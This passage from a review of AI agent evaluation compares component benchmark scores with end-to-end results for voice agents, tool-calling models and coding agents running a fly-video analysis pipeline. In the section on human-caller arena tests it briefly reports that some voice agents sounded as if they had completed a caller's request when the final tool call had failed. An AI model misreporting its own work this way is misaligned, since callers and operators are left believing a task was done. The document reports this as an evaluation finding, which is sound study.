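| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored only 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model in τ-Voice, scored 36 points below GPT-5 on clean calls there. It also seems fairly weak at using tools when requests are written. Qwen3-32B, an open text model, scored 70.7% on the same written requests. So a good part of the τ-Voice gap probably comes from differences between the models.

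However, Confetti tests one tool decision at a time, and a telephone call needs several. GPT-Realtime-1.5 kept about 92.5% of its text score with spoken input. If it kept the same share at each of five decisions, and the losses were independent, it would keep only 68% over the whole call. Small losses in a component test could therefore become a large loss on whole calls, even without noise or interruptions.

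Laskar and colleagues also looked at requests that a model handled correctly as text but incorrectly as speech. The most common error was a wrong value, such as a misheard name, which made up 40–57% of these failures. In 26–37% of the failures, the model made a broader error in its decision about using a tool. Some of these broader errors may be due to chance, because a model can also fail a written request on a second attempt. The rest suggest that speech affects a model's decisions about tools as well as its recognition of words.

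When the researchers made the written requests more ambiguous, Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2% to 37.6%, more than ten times the drop from speech. People may well speak less precisely than they write, and a test that uses recordings of clearly written sentences doesn't capture that difference.

### From 30% to 67% in eight months

Voice agents improved quickly on τ-Voice. In Sierra's plain-language account, Ray and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, from August 2025, completed 30% of the tasks, and xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, from April 2026, completed 67%. The best text models completed about 85%. Most of the gain came in about two months, when xAI improved by 29 points on the 38% its previous agent had scored on realistic calls.

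Ray and colleagues attribute the gain to explicit reasoning, which xAI had added to the new model. This explanation fits the large number of logical errors in the failed calls and the text results, where GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 by 31 points. But the comparison is between two successive products, not one model with and without reasoning, so other improvements may have contributed.

The exact score depends on who runs the test. Artificial Analysis measured the same xAI model at 52.1% in its own run of τ-Voice, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. Voice agents have continued to improve. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of October 2026, Sierra's leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 completing 84.7% of the English tasks. The best text models had scored about the same in the spring.

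### GPT-Live's two models

OpenAI launched GPT-Live in July 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026). It uses one model to think carefully and another to answer promptly, which removes the conflict between the two. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how it works.

Earlier voice systems used a small program to detect when the speaker had finished, and the large model started work only after that. The program cut the speaker off if it triggered too early and made the reply feel slow if it triggered too late. GPT-Live's voice model controls when it talks, and it keeps the conversation going while the background model reasons or calls tools. The audio travels on a separate path, so a slow database search delays its result but can't interrupt the speech.

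The voice model can only fill the time for so long. OpenAI therefore has the background model process the instructions and context as soon as a conversation begins, and keeps it ready until the end. Overlapping speech is also a problem, because other parts of ChatGPT are designed for conversations made of separate messages. A server has to determine from partial transcripts who said what and where each message ends. Deciding too early fragments the record and may change the order of messages, while waiting delays everything that depends on the record.

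Before launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice conversations to both the old and new systems, while users heard only the old one. A supporting component reached its limit earlier than expected from the load tests. Long conversations strained memory, and ordinary disconnections exposed timing faults in the shutdown process. Uberti and Malkani write that such problems had rarely appeared in short load tests because they depended on elapsed time, accumulated state and how services interacted.

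Developers who use GPT-Live choose the background model, which can come from another company. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced first place on the newest version of Sierra's benchmark for GPT-Live-1, which was tested with GPT-6 Astra as its background model. Because the score reflects both models, a developer who chooses a cheaper background model shouldn't expect the same score.

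A two-model system also has to keep both models up to date when the caller changes a request. A study by He and colleagues tested this with GPT-Live and four other commercial agents. The caller makes five requests at once, and the tools take 5 to 60 seconds to return results. While the tools run, the caller adds a request, withdraws one, or asks to hear one result first.

In cases with several tools, GPT-Live, with GPT-5.6-Terra behind it, made every expected call correctly on the first attempt 89% of the time. When the caller didn't change the requests, it reported all five results in 90% of cases. When the caller added a sixth request, it reported all six results in only 55%. When the caller withdrew a request, it left out the unwanted result in only 40%. Each of these three conditions had just 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but the differences from 90% are large.

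GPT-Live handled interruptions much better than GPT-Realtime-2. When the caller interrupted its report with a question, GPT-Live answered and then returned to the report in 90% of cases, and it left out 7% of the items. GPT-Realtime-2 never returned to the report and left out 80% of the items. The two models made tool calls about equally accurately, so accuracy with tools is a poor indicator of whether the caller will hear the results.

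### Cascades and audio-native models

Bogavelli and colleagues' EVA-Bench compares the architectures that τ-Voice leaves out. It has 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staff administration and computer support, and twelve systems tried each five times. EVA-Bench scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately. To pass on accuracy, the agent must complete the task, follow the company's policies and speak important details correctly. To pass on experience, it must speak at the right moments, keep the conversation moving and be brief.

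These are the results for five of the systems, as percentages of calls:

| System | Type | Task completed | Passed on accuracy | Passed on experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | Cascade | 61 | 50 | 1 |
| Scribe + Gemini-3-Flash + Conversational v3 | Cascade | 74 | 49 | 2 |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5-27B + Voxtral | Cascade | 42 | 21 | 27 |
| Gemini-3-Flash + Gemini-3.1-Flash-TTS | Hybrid | 67 | 43 | 0 |
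| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Audio-native | 74 | 47 | 57 |

The best cascades and the best audio-native model were about equally accurate, and no system passed more than half its calls on both measures. The difference in experience came almost entirely from timing. Cascades with stronger language models took longer to answer. The three most accurate cascades averaged over five seconds when they had to call a tool, while the two with the best experience scores averaged under 2.7 seconds but were less accurate. Improving the language model can therefore make a cascade more accurate but less pleasant to talk to. Bogavelli and colleagues used default settings and none of the usual tricks for hiding delays, such as speaking before a tool returns, so a well-tuned cascade would probably do better.

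Some cascades also failed to respond to very short remarks and spelled-out words. In a call like Anna Nowak's, such an agent could ask for the spelling, hear "N, O, W, A, K", and stay silent.

Across the seven cascades, the share of important details, such as names and codes, transcribed correctly had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Cascades that got fewer than 70% of these details right completed 37% of tasks on average, while the others completed 60%. The cascades also used different language models, so the correlation doesn't show how much a better speech recogniser alone would raise task completion.

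In EVA-Bench, accent and noise lowered task completion more for the cascades than for the audio-native models. A French accent lowered the cascades' completion by 10 points on average, as did café noise, and the two together lowered it by 19. The audio-native models lost less than 5 points with both, though noise disrupted their timing. Not all audio-native models cope well with accents, however. In τ-Voice, accents alone lowered the score of xAI's audio-native agent by 18 points. EVA-Bench used only one French-accented voice and tested no model from xAI.

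Results also varied from one attempt to the next. The cascade with GPT-5.4 passed on accuracy at least once in five attempts in 81% of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing five times in a row was 22%.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five audio-native systems on five kinds of customer service and on guiding a pedestrian through city streets. The best system, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of tasks on the first attempt. The same model scored 67% in Sierra's test, so the choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of system. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 20% of the banking tasks and 67% of the travel tasks, although both sets contain the same types of conversation.

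Conversational skill was a poor predictor of task completion. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic completed about 1% of the tasks, even though it scored 0.57 for turn-taking, not far behind the best system's 0.65, and ignored at least 96% of distracting sounds in every setting. It failed mostly by making fewer tool calls than the task required, and an agent that seldom acts is also unlikely to react to distracting sounds.

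In DuplexWorld, too, mishearing limited performance but did not fully explain it. The systems misheard about one in six of the names, numbers and codes that callers gave to prove their identity. GPT-Realtime-2.1 had the lowest error rate on these, at 10.4%, compared with 14.4% for Grok. But Grok completed more tasks overall, 49% compared with 43%.

A fairer comparison of architectures would use the same model both ways. Tam, Chang and Chen (2026) did this in *The Context Trap* with three small open models that can answer in speech or text. They tested each model with speech as both input and output, and also as the middle of a cascade. They used 500 sales conversations that begin as small talk and turn to a task, such as finding a restaurant. A language model graded transcripts of the replies out of 100.

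Two Qwen-Omni models conversed less naturally when they worked directly in speech than in a cascade, where they worked through text. Qwen-Omni-3B scored 73.7 for naturalness in the cascade and 28.9 in direct speech, while the larger Qwen-Omni-7B scored 82.7 and 68.2. In direct speech, the 3B model's score fell from 51.4 to 23.9 within seven turns as it repeated itself and forgot earlier remarks. Sound quality stayed steady throughout, so the synthetic voice doesn't explain the lower scores.

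Tam and colleagues conclude that direct speech models consistently do worse, but their third model, MiMo-Audio, scored higher in direct speech (71.1) than in the cascade (66.0). It did so even though it misunderstood the customer more often in direct speech. All three models are small and date from 2025. The results from EVA-Bench and from Laskar and colleagues suggest that strong commercial models lose far less, and that neither architecture is reliably more accurate.

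### Distress in the caller's voice

A cascade's language model never receives the sound, so it can't respond to a caller's tone. An audio-native model could, but *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) found that tone had almost no effect on what such models did.

The study tested four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in three situations where the right decision depends on how the speaker sounds. An emergency dispatcher calls back a number after a dropped call, and the person who answers cries while insisting that everything is fine. A bank officer checks a transfer of $8,400, and the customer authorises it in a frightened voice. A recruiter for a food drive hears "Sign me up" in a mocking tone. Each situation also had a version with the same opening words in a calm or sincere voice. The voices were synthetic, but five listeners recognised the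 intended emotion every time.

Each of the four systems handled each call five times. They ended the emergency call routinely in all 20 runs with the crying caller and approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20. They also signed up the sarcastic volunteer in all 20, although the recruiter's instructions told the system to listen for whether a caller who agreed was actually willing.

The researchers then played the opening clips again and asked a direct question, such as "Does this speaker sound distressed?" Three of the four systems answered well. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus said yes to every crying, frightened or sarcastic clip and no to every calm or sincere one. It would get full marks on a component test of emotion recognition, yet its decisions on the calls did not change with the speaker's tone.

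The direct question makes the task easier by signaling that the tone matters. On a call, the agent has to recognize this unprompted while also following a procedure. The dispatcher's instructions described a "short, routine callback", which may have made the systems more likely to hang up.

Bartelds and colleagues tried to close the gap with stronger instructions. The first version told the systems to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. The second added that they should not act on the words alone if the tone suggested danger, pressure or insincerity. At the bank, the second version helped, and the systems passed the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs. With the first version, GPT Realtime 2 stopped the calm customer's transfer as often as the frightened one's.

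The emergency calls hardly changed. With both instructions, the systems still ended 39 of 40 calls with the crying caller, although they mentioned the distress more often before hanging up. GPT-Live came out after this test. Its background model works from text, so it could take a caller's tone into account only if the voice model described that tone in words.

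## Do component scores predict end-to-end scores across systems?

Nova 2 Sonic and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus each did well on a component test and badly on whole calls, but we would need both kinds of score for a larger group of systems to know how common this is. Component scores might predict what share of its calls an agent will complete, or only which agents will complete more than others. A ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two agents, but a clinic deciding whether to let any agent take bookings needs to know the completion rate. If every system's end-to-end score were 40 points below its component score, the component scores would be far too high but would still rank the systems perfectly, and anyone who knew the gap could correct for it.

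### Telephone systems from 1997 to 2001

Researchers at AT&T worked on a version of this problem in 1997. Earlier work had compared two agents that gave train times by telephone. One asked callers to confirm each detail and completed more tasks, but its calls were about twice as long. Nobody could say whether the additional completed tasks mattered more than the longer calls.

Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting callers' ratings decide. Callers carry out set tasks and then rate their satisfaction, and a regression (a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict an outcome) combines the other measurements into one formula:

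Performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, corrected for what an agent would get right by chance. Each cᵢ is a quantity to minimize, such as the number of remarks used to repair a misunderstanding. N puts all the measurements on a common scale, and the regression estimates the weights α and wᵢ.

Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method on invented data for 16 callers. The formula gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, and it accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The agent with more successes scored lower because its calls averaged 27 repair remarks, compared with 10 for the other agent. The researchers warned against applying a formula fitted to one agent or task to others.

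User satisfaction was much harder to predict in real calls. In the Communicator programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, paid participants phoned experimental systems to plan trips. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to 662 calls from 2000 and 1,242 from 2001. It explained 38% of the variation in satisfaction in 2000 and 27% in 2001.

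The weights changed too. Task completion mattered most in 2000, and the length of the call mattered most in 2001. This may be partly because callers tried every system over a few days in 2000, but each used only one system for months in 2001. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes direct tests of whether such formulas transfer, in which predictions were much better for a train-timetable system than for a voice-dialling system.

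These formulas predict how callers felt rather than whether they got their flights. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, looked at task completion in the same two sets of calls. When they grouped calls by type of trip, completion fell almost in a straight line as word error rate rose. For individual calls, word error rate explained only 12% of the variation in completion in 2000 and 11% in 2001. Grouping averages out luck and differences between callers, so a component's score can predict averages much better than it predicts the outcome of any one call. The 0.93 correlation in EVA-Bench between transcribing important details and completing tasks also came from averages, over just seven cascades.

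Recognition still had a sizeable effect. A 10-point increase in word error rate was associated with about nine fewer completed calls per hundred in 2000 and seven fewer in 2001. Sanders and Le credit the improvement to better ways of completing the task despite recognition errors. Some systems with only moderately good recognition completed many tasks, and most calls succeeded when the word error rate was 50% or less.

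Sanders and Le also expected errors on key words, such as cities, airlines and dates, to matter more than other errors, but measures that gave these words extra weight predicted success no better than the ordinary word error rate. They attribute this to callers noticing and correcting a wrong city, a correction that is more likely to work if the system recognises words well in general. That may not hold for a call like Anna Nowak's, where the caller can't see how the agent has spelled her name.

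The model explained 7% of the variation in completion as reported by callers in 2001. Adding callers' ratings raised this to 23%, and nearly all of the increase came from their ratings of whether the system had behaved as they expected. Sanders and Le took this as a sign that dialogue handling, which none of their component measures captured, mattered.

### Twenty-seven voice systems in November 2026

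A more recent comparison comes from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. In mid-November 2026 it listed separate scores for speech reasoning, conversational dynamics and τ-Voice. Speech reasoning is the Big Bench Audio test of spoken questions. The dynamics test checks whether a model waits through a pause, takes its turn, deals with an interruption, and carries on talking when the listener says "mm-hmm". Twenty-seven systems had scores for both reasoning and τ-Voice, including these nine:

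| System | Speech reasoning (%) | Dynamics (%) | τ-Voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 98.9 | – | 79.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra) | 90.1 | 94.9 | 74.5 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 97.7 | 91.9 | 68.6 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2 | 98.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 96.6 | 95.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (Minimal) | 71.8 | 96.1 | 30.8 |
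| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7 | 96.1 | 30.1 |
| GPT Realtime Mini | 63.6 | 95.7 | 15.1 |

Component scores poorly predict the level of end-to-end scores. Across the 27 systems, the average was 87% for speech reasoning and 42% for τ-Voice. No single correction would fix this because the shortfall varies so much between systems. The series rule multiplies the two component scores, which gives an expected score of 88% for Gemini 3.8 Live and 86% for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. The integration gap is then 58 points for Gemini 3.8 Live and 11 points for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. The rule is crude here because a call contains many decisions and turns, but it is equally crude for both systems.

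Reasoning scores better predict how the systems rank. Their correlation with τ-Voice scores is 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In 78% of pairs, the system with the higher reasoning score also completed more calls, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Conversational dynamics is a much weaker predictor than reasoning. Across the 26 systems that had all three scores, the correlation with τ-Voice scores was 0.27 for dynamics and 0.64 for reasoning. Twenty-one of these systems scored above 90% for dynamics, but their τ-Voice scores ranged from 15% to 75%. Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus had the highest scores of the group on both component tests but came seventh on τ-Voice.

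A straight line fitted to the 27 systems rises by about one τ-Voice point for each point of reasoning, and its predictions are typically off by about 14 points. It predicts 46% for Gemini 3.8 Live, which is 16 points too high, and 45% for GPT-Live-1 with Astra, which is 30 points too low. Even for a perfect reasoning score, it predicts only 55%, which six of the systems had already passed.

The correlation doesn't show that better reasoning causes better calls, because newer and larger models tend to improve at many things together. Such a common factor can raise scores on two tests even if neither skill depends on the other. The correlation is still enough for ranking systems, as long as the next system has improved in the same all-round way, but it is less useful for predicting the effect of improving one component.

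Comparing settings of the same model reduces this problem. When GPT-Realtime-2 went from minimal to high reasoning effort, its reasoning score rose by 25 points and its τ-Voice score by 9. Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking scored 6 points higher on reasoning and 38 points higher on τ-Voice than the ordinary version. Extra thinking helped in both cases, but the size of the gain on the component test did not predict the size of the gain on whole calls.

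### How far to trust the voice table

With only 27 systems, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.36 and 0.83, even if the systems were independent of one another. The plausible range is wider than that because OpenAI supplied twelve of the systems and GPT-Realtime-2 appears three times with different settings. Some scores are also noisier than others, since both GPT-Live-1 entries and GPT-Realtime-2 (Minimal) are based on one trial each, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) on two.

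GPT-Live-1 was also tested on τ-Voice under different conditions. Artificial Analysis used the settings Sierra recommends for it, which include a different way of generating the simulated caller's speech. The voice model also got extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool calls to its background model. These instructions may have raised its score compared with systems that had only the shared ones.

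The table may also mix two versions of the benchmark. Version 2.0 of τ-Voice has fewer tasks and uses a newer model to play the caller, and Artificial Analysis warns that version 2.0 scores aren't comparable with those from version 1.0. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) published τ-Voice scores of 52.1% for Grok's first voice model and 39.8% for GPT-Realtime-2 (High). The November table repeats both figures, so they probably come from version 1.0, while the special settings for GPT-Live-1 belong to version 2.0. Some of the 35-point difference between GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Realtime-2 could therefore reflect a change in the test.

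Without the two GPT-Live entries, the correlation between reasoning and τ-Voice scores rises slightly, to 0.69. The general relationship therefore doesn't depend on those entries, although the most striking exception to it does.

### Calls with people

τ-Voice is itself only a simulation, and a buyer will want to know whether it predicts success with human callers. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid participants phone two unidentified systems with the same request and then choose the one they preferred. Fifteen of the 35 scenarios require the agent to use tools. One participant might book a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, and another might order two pizzas and a side for under $45.

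The 22 systems with both scores in the November table had an average success rate of 85% in the arena and 46% on τ-Voice. The arena's tasks are simpler, and its scoring is more lenient. The arena counts a call as successful if the agent makes the right final tool call, and it excludes calls in which the participant strayed from the task. If the participant never spelled a name, a small misspelling, such as "Novak" for "Nowak", doesn't matter as long as the request goes through.

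The arena also ranks the systems differently. Gemini 3.8 Live succeeded in 93.2% of its arena calls and GPT-Live-1 with Astra in 87.4%, whereas GPT-Live-1 with Astra led by 44 points on τ-Voice. The arena's margins of error are fairly wide. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives GPT-Realtime-1.5 a success rate of 85.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80.8% to 88.6%. The two systems' order in the arena may therefore be due to chance, but GPT-Live-1 with Astra does not have a lead there like the one it had on τ-Voice.

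Across all 22 systems, success in the arena had a correlation of 0.37 with scores on τ-Voice, which tests whole tasks, and 0.46 with scores on speech reasoning, a component test. With so few systems, the difference between the two correlations means little. Still, a test of one kind of whole task doesn't necessarily predict success at another kind well. Booking a dentist's appointment may depend mostly on skills that nearly all these systems have, while rebooking a flight under an airline's rules depends on skills that many of them lack.

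People's preferences ranked the systems differently from task completion. At the launch in August, participants liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (Minimal) best, though it completed only 74.6% of tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most, 94.7%, but came ninth for preference in the Artificial Analysis ranking. Participants tended to prefer systems that answered quickly and sounded natural. Artificial Analysis notes that some agents sounded as if they had done what the caller asked when the final tool call had failed. Ratings like those in the Communicator studies can therefore be high even when the agent hasn't done the task.

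### Text models and their tools

Text-based models show a similar drop in performance from single steps to whole tasks. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests function calls (a model's written requests to a tool) both singly and in longer conversations. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models are fairly good at picking the right function for a single request but do substantially worse when they have to track a conversation over several turns, decide whether to use a tool at all, or plan a long series of calls.

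How models write their calls also matters. In tests that require several functions, models using a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77 times on average, compared with 21 for models that followed written instructions. Albayaydh and colleagues also describe web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks when these came within a longer history. These results measure levels of performance, but they don't show whether the models that are best at single calls are also best at long conversations.

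A component score may not even rank models consistently on the component it measures. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well models operate individual controls on web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. The benchmark has 2,910 tasks, which take people a median of two steps each. The researchers gave the same models the same tasks through different interfaces. In one, the model saw a screenshot and a text description of the page's controls, and chose a control by its label. In another, it saw only the screenshot and had to give the coordinates to click.

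| Tasks completed (%) | Screenshot and text | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 77.1 |

GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with the text description but was 35 points behind without it. A developer whose agent works from screenshots alone would choose badly by relying on the first column. So before using a component score to predict how an agent will do, it is worth checking that the model had the same interface in the component test as it will have in the agent.

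### Scores near the ceiling

Component tests become less informative as systems approach a perfect score (saturation). In June 2026, the best speech reasoning score in Artificial Analysis' new index was 97.1%, and the best τ-Voice score was 52.1%. By November, the best scores among the 27 systems were 99.2% on speech reasoning and 79.9% on τ-Voice. The τ-Voice increase is uncertain because the benchmark version may have changed, but the speech reasoning score could have risen by at most 2.9 points.

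Fifteen of the 27 systems scored above 90% on reasoning, and their τ-Voice scores ranged from 27% to 80%. Within this group, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.33. Statisticians would expect such a drop because the range of reasoning scores is restricted. When systems have similar reasoning scores, differences in reasoning can explain little of the variation in their τ-Voice scores, and other factors that affect a call matter relatively more.

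If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, a formula gives the size of the drop. Let r be the correlation in the whole group, and let k be the spread of reasoning scores in the narrow group divided by their spread in the whole group. The correlation in the narrow group is then

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

The standard deviation of the reasoning scores is 11.8 points for all 27 systems and 2.8 for the top 15, so k is about 0.23. With r at 0.65, the formula predicts a drop to 0.20, so the smaller observed drop to 0.33 is not surprising.

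But restricted range does not explain the results in this table well. Without GPT-Live-1 with Astra, the correlation among the other 14 top systems is 0.76, higher than in the whole group. The seven systems above 97% on reasoning all scored at least 47% on τ-Voice, while the other seven, between 91% and 97%, all scored below 46%. A dividing line like this is easy to find after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new systems.

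The relationship may be so strong because, under the series rule, small differences between high scores have a large effect on long tasks. A rise from 96% to 99% cuts errors by three quarters, but a straight-line fit predicts the same gain from it as from any other three-point rise, which is partly why its forecasts for the best systems were too low. Comparing error rates instead of scores would help, although it would also magnify the noise. With 1,000 questions, a score of 97% has a margin of error of about one point either way, so the test can't distinguish a system at 96.6% from one at 97.2%.

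GPT-Live-1 breaks the pattern for a different reason, and a finer reasoning test might not help. On τ-Voice, its voice model was instructed to leave the reasoning to a background model. If the voice model answered more of the Big Bench Audio questions by itself, its 90.1% score there is little evidence of the background model's reasoning ability. A relationship found among systems of one design may not hold for systems built differently.

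Changing how a test is scored can reveal differences that are hidden when scores are near the maximum. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try, the average for these five fell to 85.8%.

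Part of that fall is arithmetic, since four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. The spread between models is more informative. Kelly and colleagues show twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that scored 98.5–100% for success within four tries but anywhere from 18.6% to 92.4% for consistent success. Some models that look as capable as the rest on the first measure would therefore be unsuitable for a job that has to go right every time.

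The researchers kept only easy questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results probably exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy questions in general. They also left out tools and harnesses to test the model alone. Researchers would need to compare many agents to find out whether consistency on single questions predicts an agent's success better than ordinary accuracy does.

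## Experiments that test stages alone and then together

Correlations across systems can't show why any one system does worse on whole tasks, because systems differ in many ways at once. Researchers can get closer to the cause by testing the same agent on each stage of a job alone and then on the whole job. Horstmann and colleagues did this with their seven-stage analysis of fly videos, which runs from tracking the flies to a statistical test of how they walk.

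### Seven stages, alone and in a pipeline

The coding agents Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, attempted both the individual stages and the whole analysis, with three attempts at each task. Newer models have since superseded both models. To judge whether a scientist would accept an agent's program in place of their own, the researchers compared its output with human labels or with the results of a scientist's program. The agents developed their programs on small samples, such as three of the 44 videos, and the researchers then ran the programs on the full set. For stages with many test videos, a program passed only if it met the standard on at least 95% of them.

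The table shows how many of three attempts passed. In the pipeline runs, the agents received written instructions for all seven stages.

| Stage | Claude Code, alone | Claude Code, pipeline | Codex, alone | Codex, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the flies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Align coordinates | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Locate body points | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Classify walking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Final statistical test | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

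The table leaves out two stages that the researchers couldn't score in the pipeline without correct tracking. When they tested each stage alone, both agents always passed at computing measures of behaviour but never at dividing leg movements into time on the ground and time in the air.

The two agents passed 16 of 18 attempts at aligning coordinates, locating body points and classifying walking when these stages were tested alone, but only 5 of 18 in the pipeline. Poor tracking can't explain the drop, because the researchers scored these stages independently of the agents' earlier outputs, for example by running the finished models on separate test data.

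The drop was much larger for some stages than for others. Claude Code's average score for aligning coordinates fell only from 1.93 alone to 1.92 in the pipeline, out of a maximum of 2. Small errors were enough to push this score below a strict threshold. For locating body points, where 1 is the pass mark, Claude Code's average fell from 1.38 to 0.70 and Codex's from 1.36 to 0.25. The thresholds mattered little overall, since doubling the permitted error left 92% of all verdicts unchanged.

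Neither agent ever passed the final test as part of the pipeline. The score is the share of the ten genetic lines for which the agent correctly judges whether the nerve cells affect how the flies walk. When this stage was run alone, Claude Code judged all ten lines correctly every time. In the pipeline it averaged 0.47, and Codex averaged 0.30. Across all twelve whole-job runs, including six in which the agents had only a description of the goal, they found 1 of 48 real effects. Forty-eight effects over twelve runs implies four among the ten lines, so reporting no effect for every line would have scored 0.6.

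### Substituting correct answers

One possible explanation is *error propagation*, in which a mistake in one stage causes failures in later stages that depend on its output. An *oracle substitution* tests for this by replacing a stage's output with the correct answer and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. If the final result improves, errors in that stage were causing some of the system's failures.

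Body tracking seemed the most likely cause of the failures, because it failed in every attempt and most later stages use its output. Horstmann and colleagues took the programs the agents had written in the pipeline runs and fed them correct tracks. They then gave the final stage correct inputs from all the earlier stages.

| Score on the final test | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage alone | 1.00 | 0.73 |
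| Whole pipeline | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Pipeline with correct tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Pipeline with all earlier stages correct | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Correct tracking barely helped, and every run still failed. With all earlier stages correct, three of the six runs passed.

Poor tracking can do serious harm even if correcting it alone improves the result very little. Suppose a result needs both correct tracks and correct body points, and an agent gets both wrong every time. Correcting either one alone leaves the success rate at zero, while correcting both raises it to 100%. So the improvement from correcting the tracks depends on whether the body points are already correct. A fairer test of tracking would also correct every other stage and see how much damage remained. Horstmann and colleagues didn't run this test, but the agents' trackers scored below 0.05 in the pipeline, where 1 is a pass, so poor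 tracking would probably have ruined the result even if every other stage had been correct.

The substitution also came after the agents had finished writing their code. While they were building the later stages, the only tracks they had to check their work against for most of the data were the bad ones from their own trackers. An agent with correct tracks from the start might have written better code, so a better tracker might have helped more than the small gain from the substitution suggests.

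With correct inputs to the final stage, both agents scored close to what they had achieved on that stage alone. Horstmann and colleagues interpret Claude Code's 0.93 as a sign that its final stage was also slightly weaker in the pipeline, but that average comes from two perfect runs and one with two wrong lines. Codex's 0.73 on the stage alone also depends heavily on one of its three attempts, in which it judged only three lines correctly. Three runs are too few to interpret such small differences. The correct inputs raised Claude Code's score from 0.47 to 0.93 and Codex's from 0.30 to 0.83. These gains are much larger, so bad inputs explain most of the failure of the final test.

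### Weaker work on a larger job

Error propagation explains why the last stage failed, but not why the agents did worse at stages that the researchers scored independently. One explanation, found in the agents' code, is that when they had to do the whole pipeline, they built simpler versions of those stages and made basic mistakes that they hadn't made on single stages.

The agents' most basic mistake was saving models in the wrong format. Across the six pipeline runs, nearly half of the files containing body-point or walking models didn't follow the format in the instructions, so the researchers couldn't test them. This problem didn't occur in the single-stage tasks, where the instructions were the same but each agent had only one model to submit.

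Codex's results for classifying walking show how much this could matter. Two of its three pipeline scores must have been zero, given their average and spread, and a working classifier can't score zero on this scale. The third was about 3.4, nearly three times Codex's average on the stage alone. So Codex could still build a good classifier during the larger job, but twice failed to deliver a usable one. Someone who noticed such a mistake could correct it in minutes.

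The agents also took shortcuts in training. Claude Code trained its body-point models for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation, which it had used in every single-stage attempt. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images so that a model copes better with new ones. The walking classifiers lacked measurements taken over several neighbouring frames, which every single-stage version had included.

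Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble following long instructions and sustaining attention over a large task. The shortened training may instead be due to the time limit on every task, since an agent with seven stages to build may reasonably spend less time on each. The time limit doesn't explain the wrong file formats well, though, because saving a file in the right format takes no extra time.

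The agents were also bad at judging time. In four cases across the study, an agent stopped a training process because it thought the process had been running 13 to 42 times longer than it had. Claude Code once stopped a process after 11 minutes because it mistook a figure of 458 minutes for elapsed time. The figure was the total time for many processor cores working at once.

Planning the analysis was not the main difficulty. Given only a description of the scientific goal, the agents merged stages or replaced them with cruder methods, and scored 0.47 and 0.23 on the final test. With instructions for all seven stages, they had a sound plan but scored about the same, 0.47 and 0.30.

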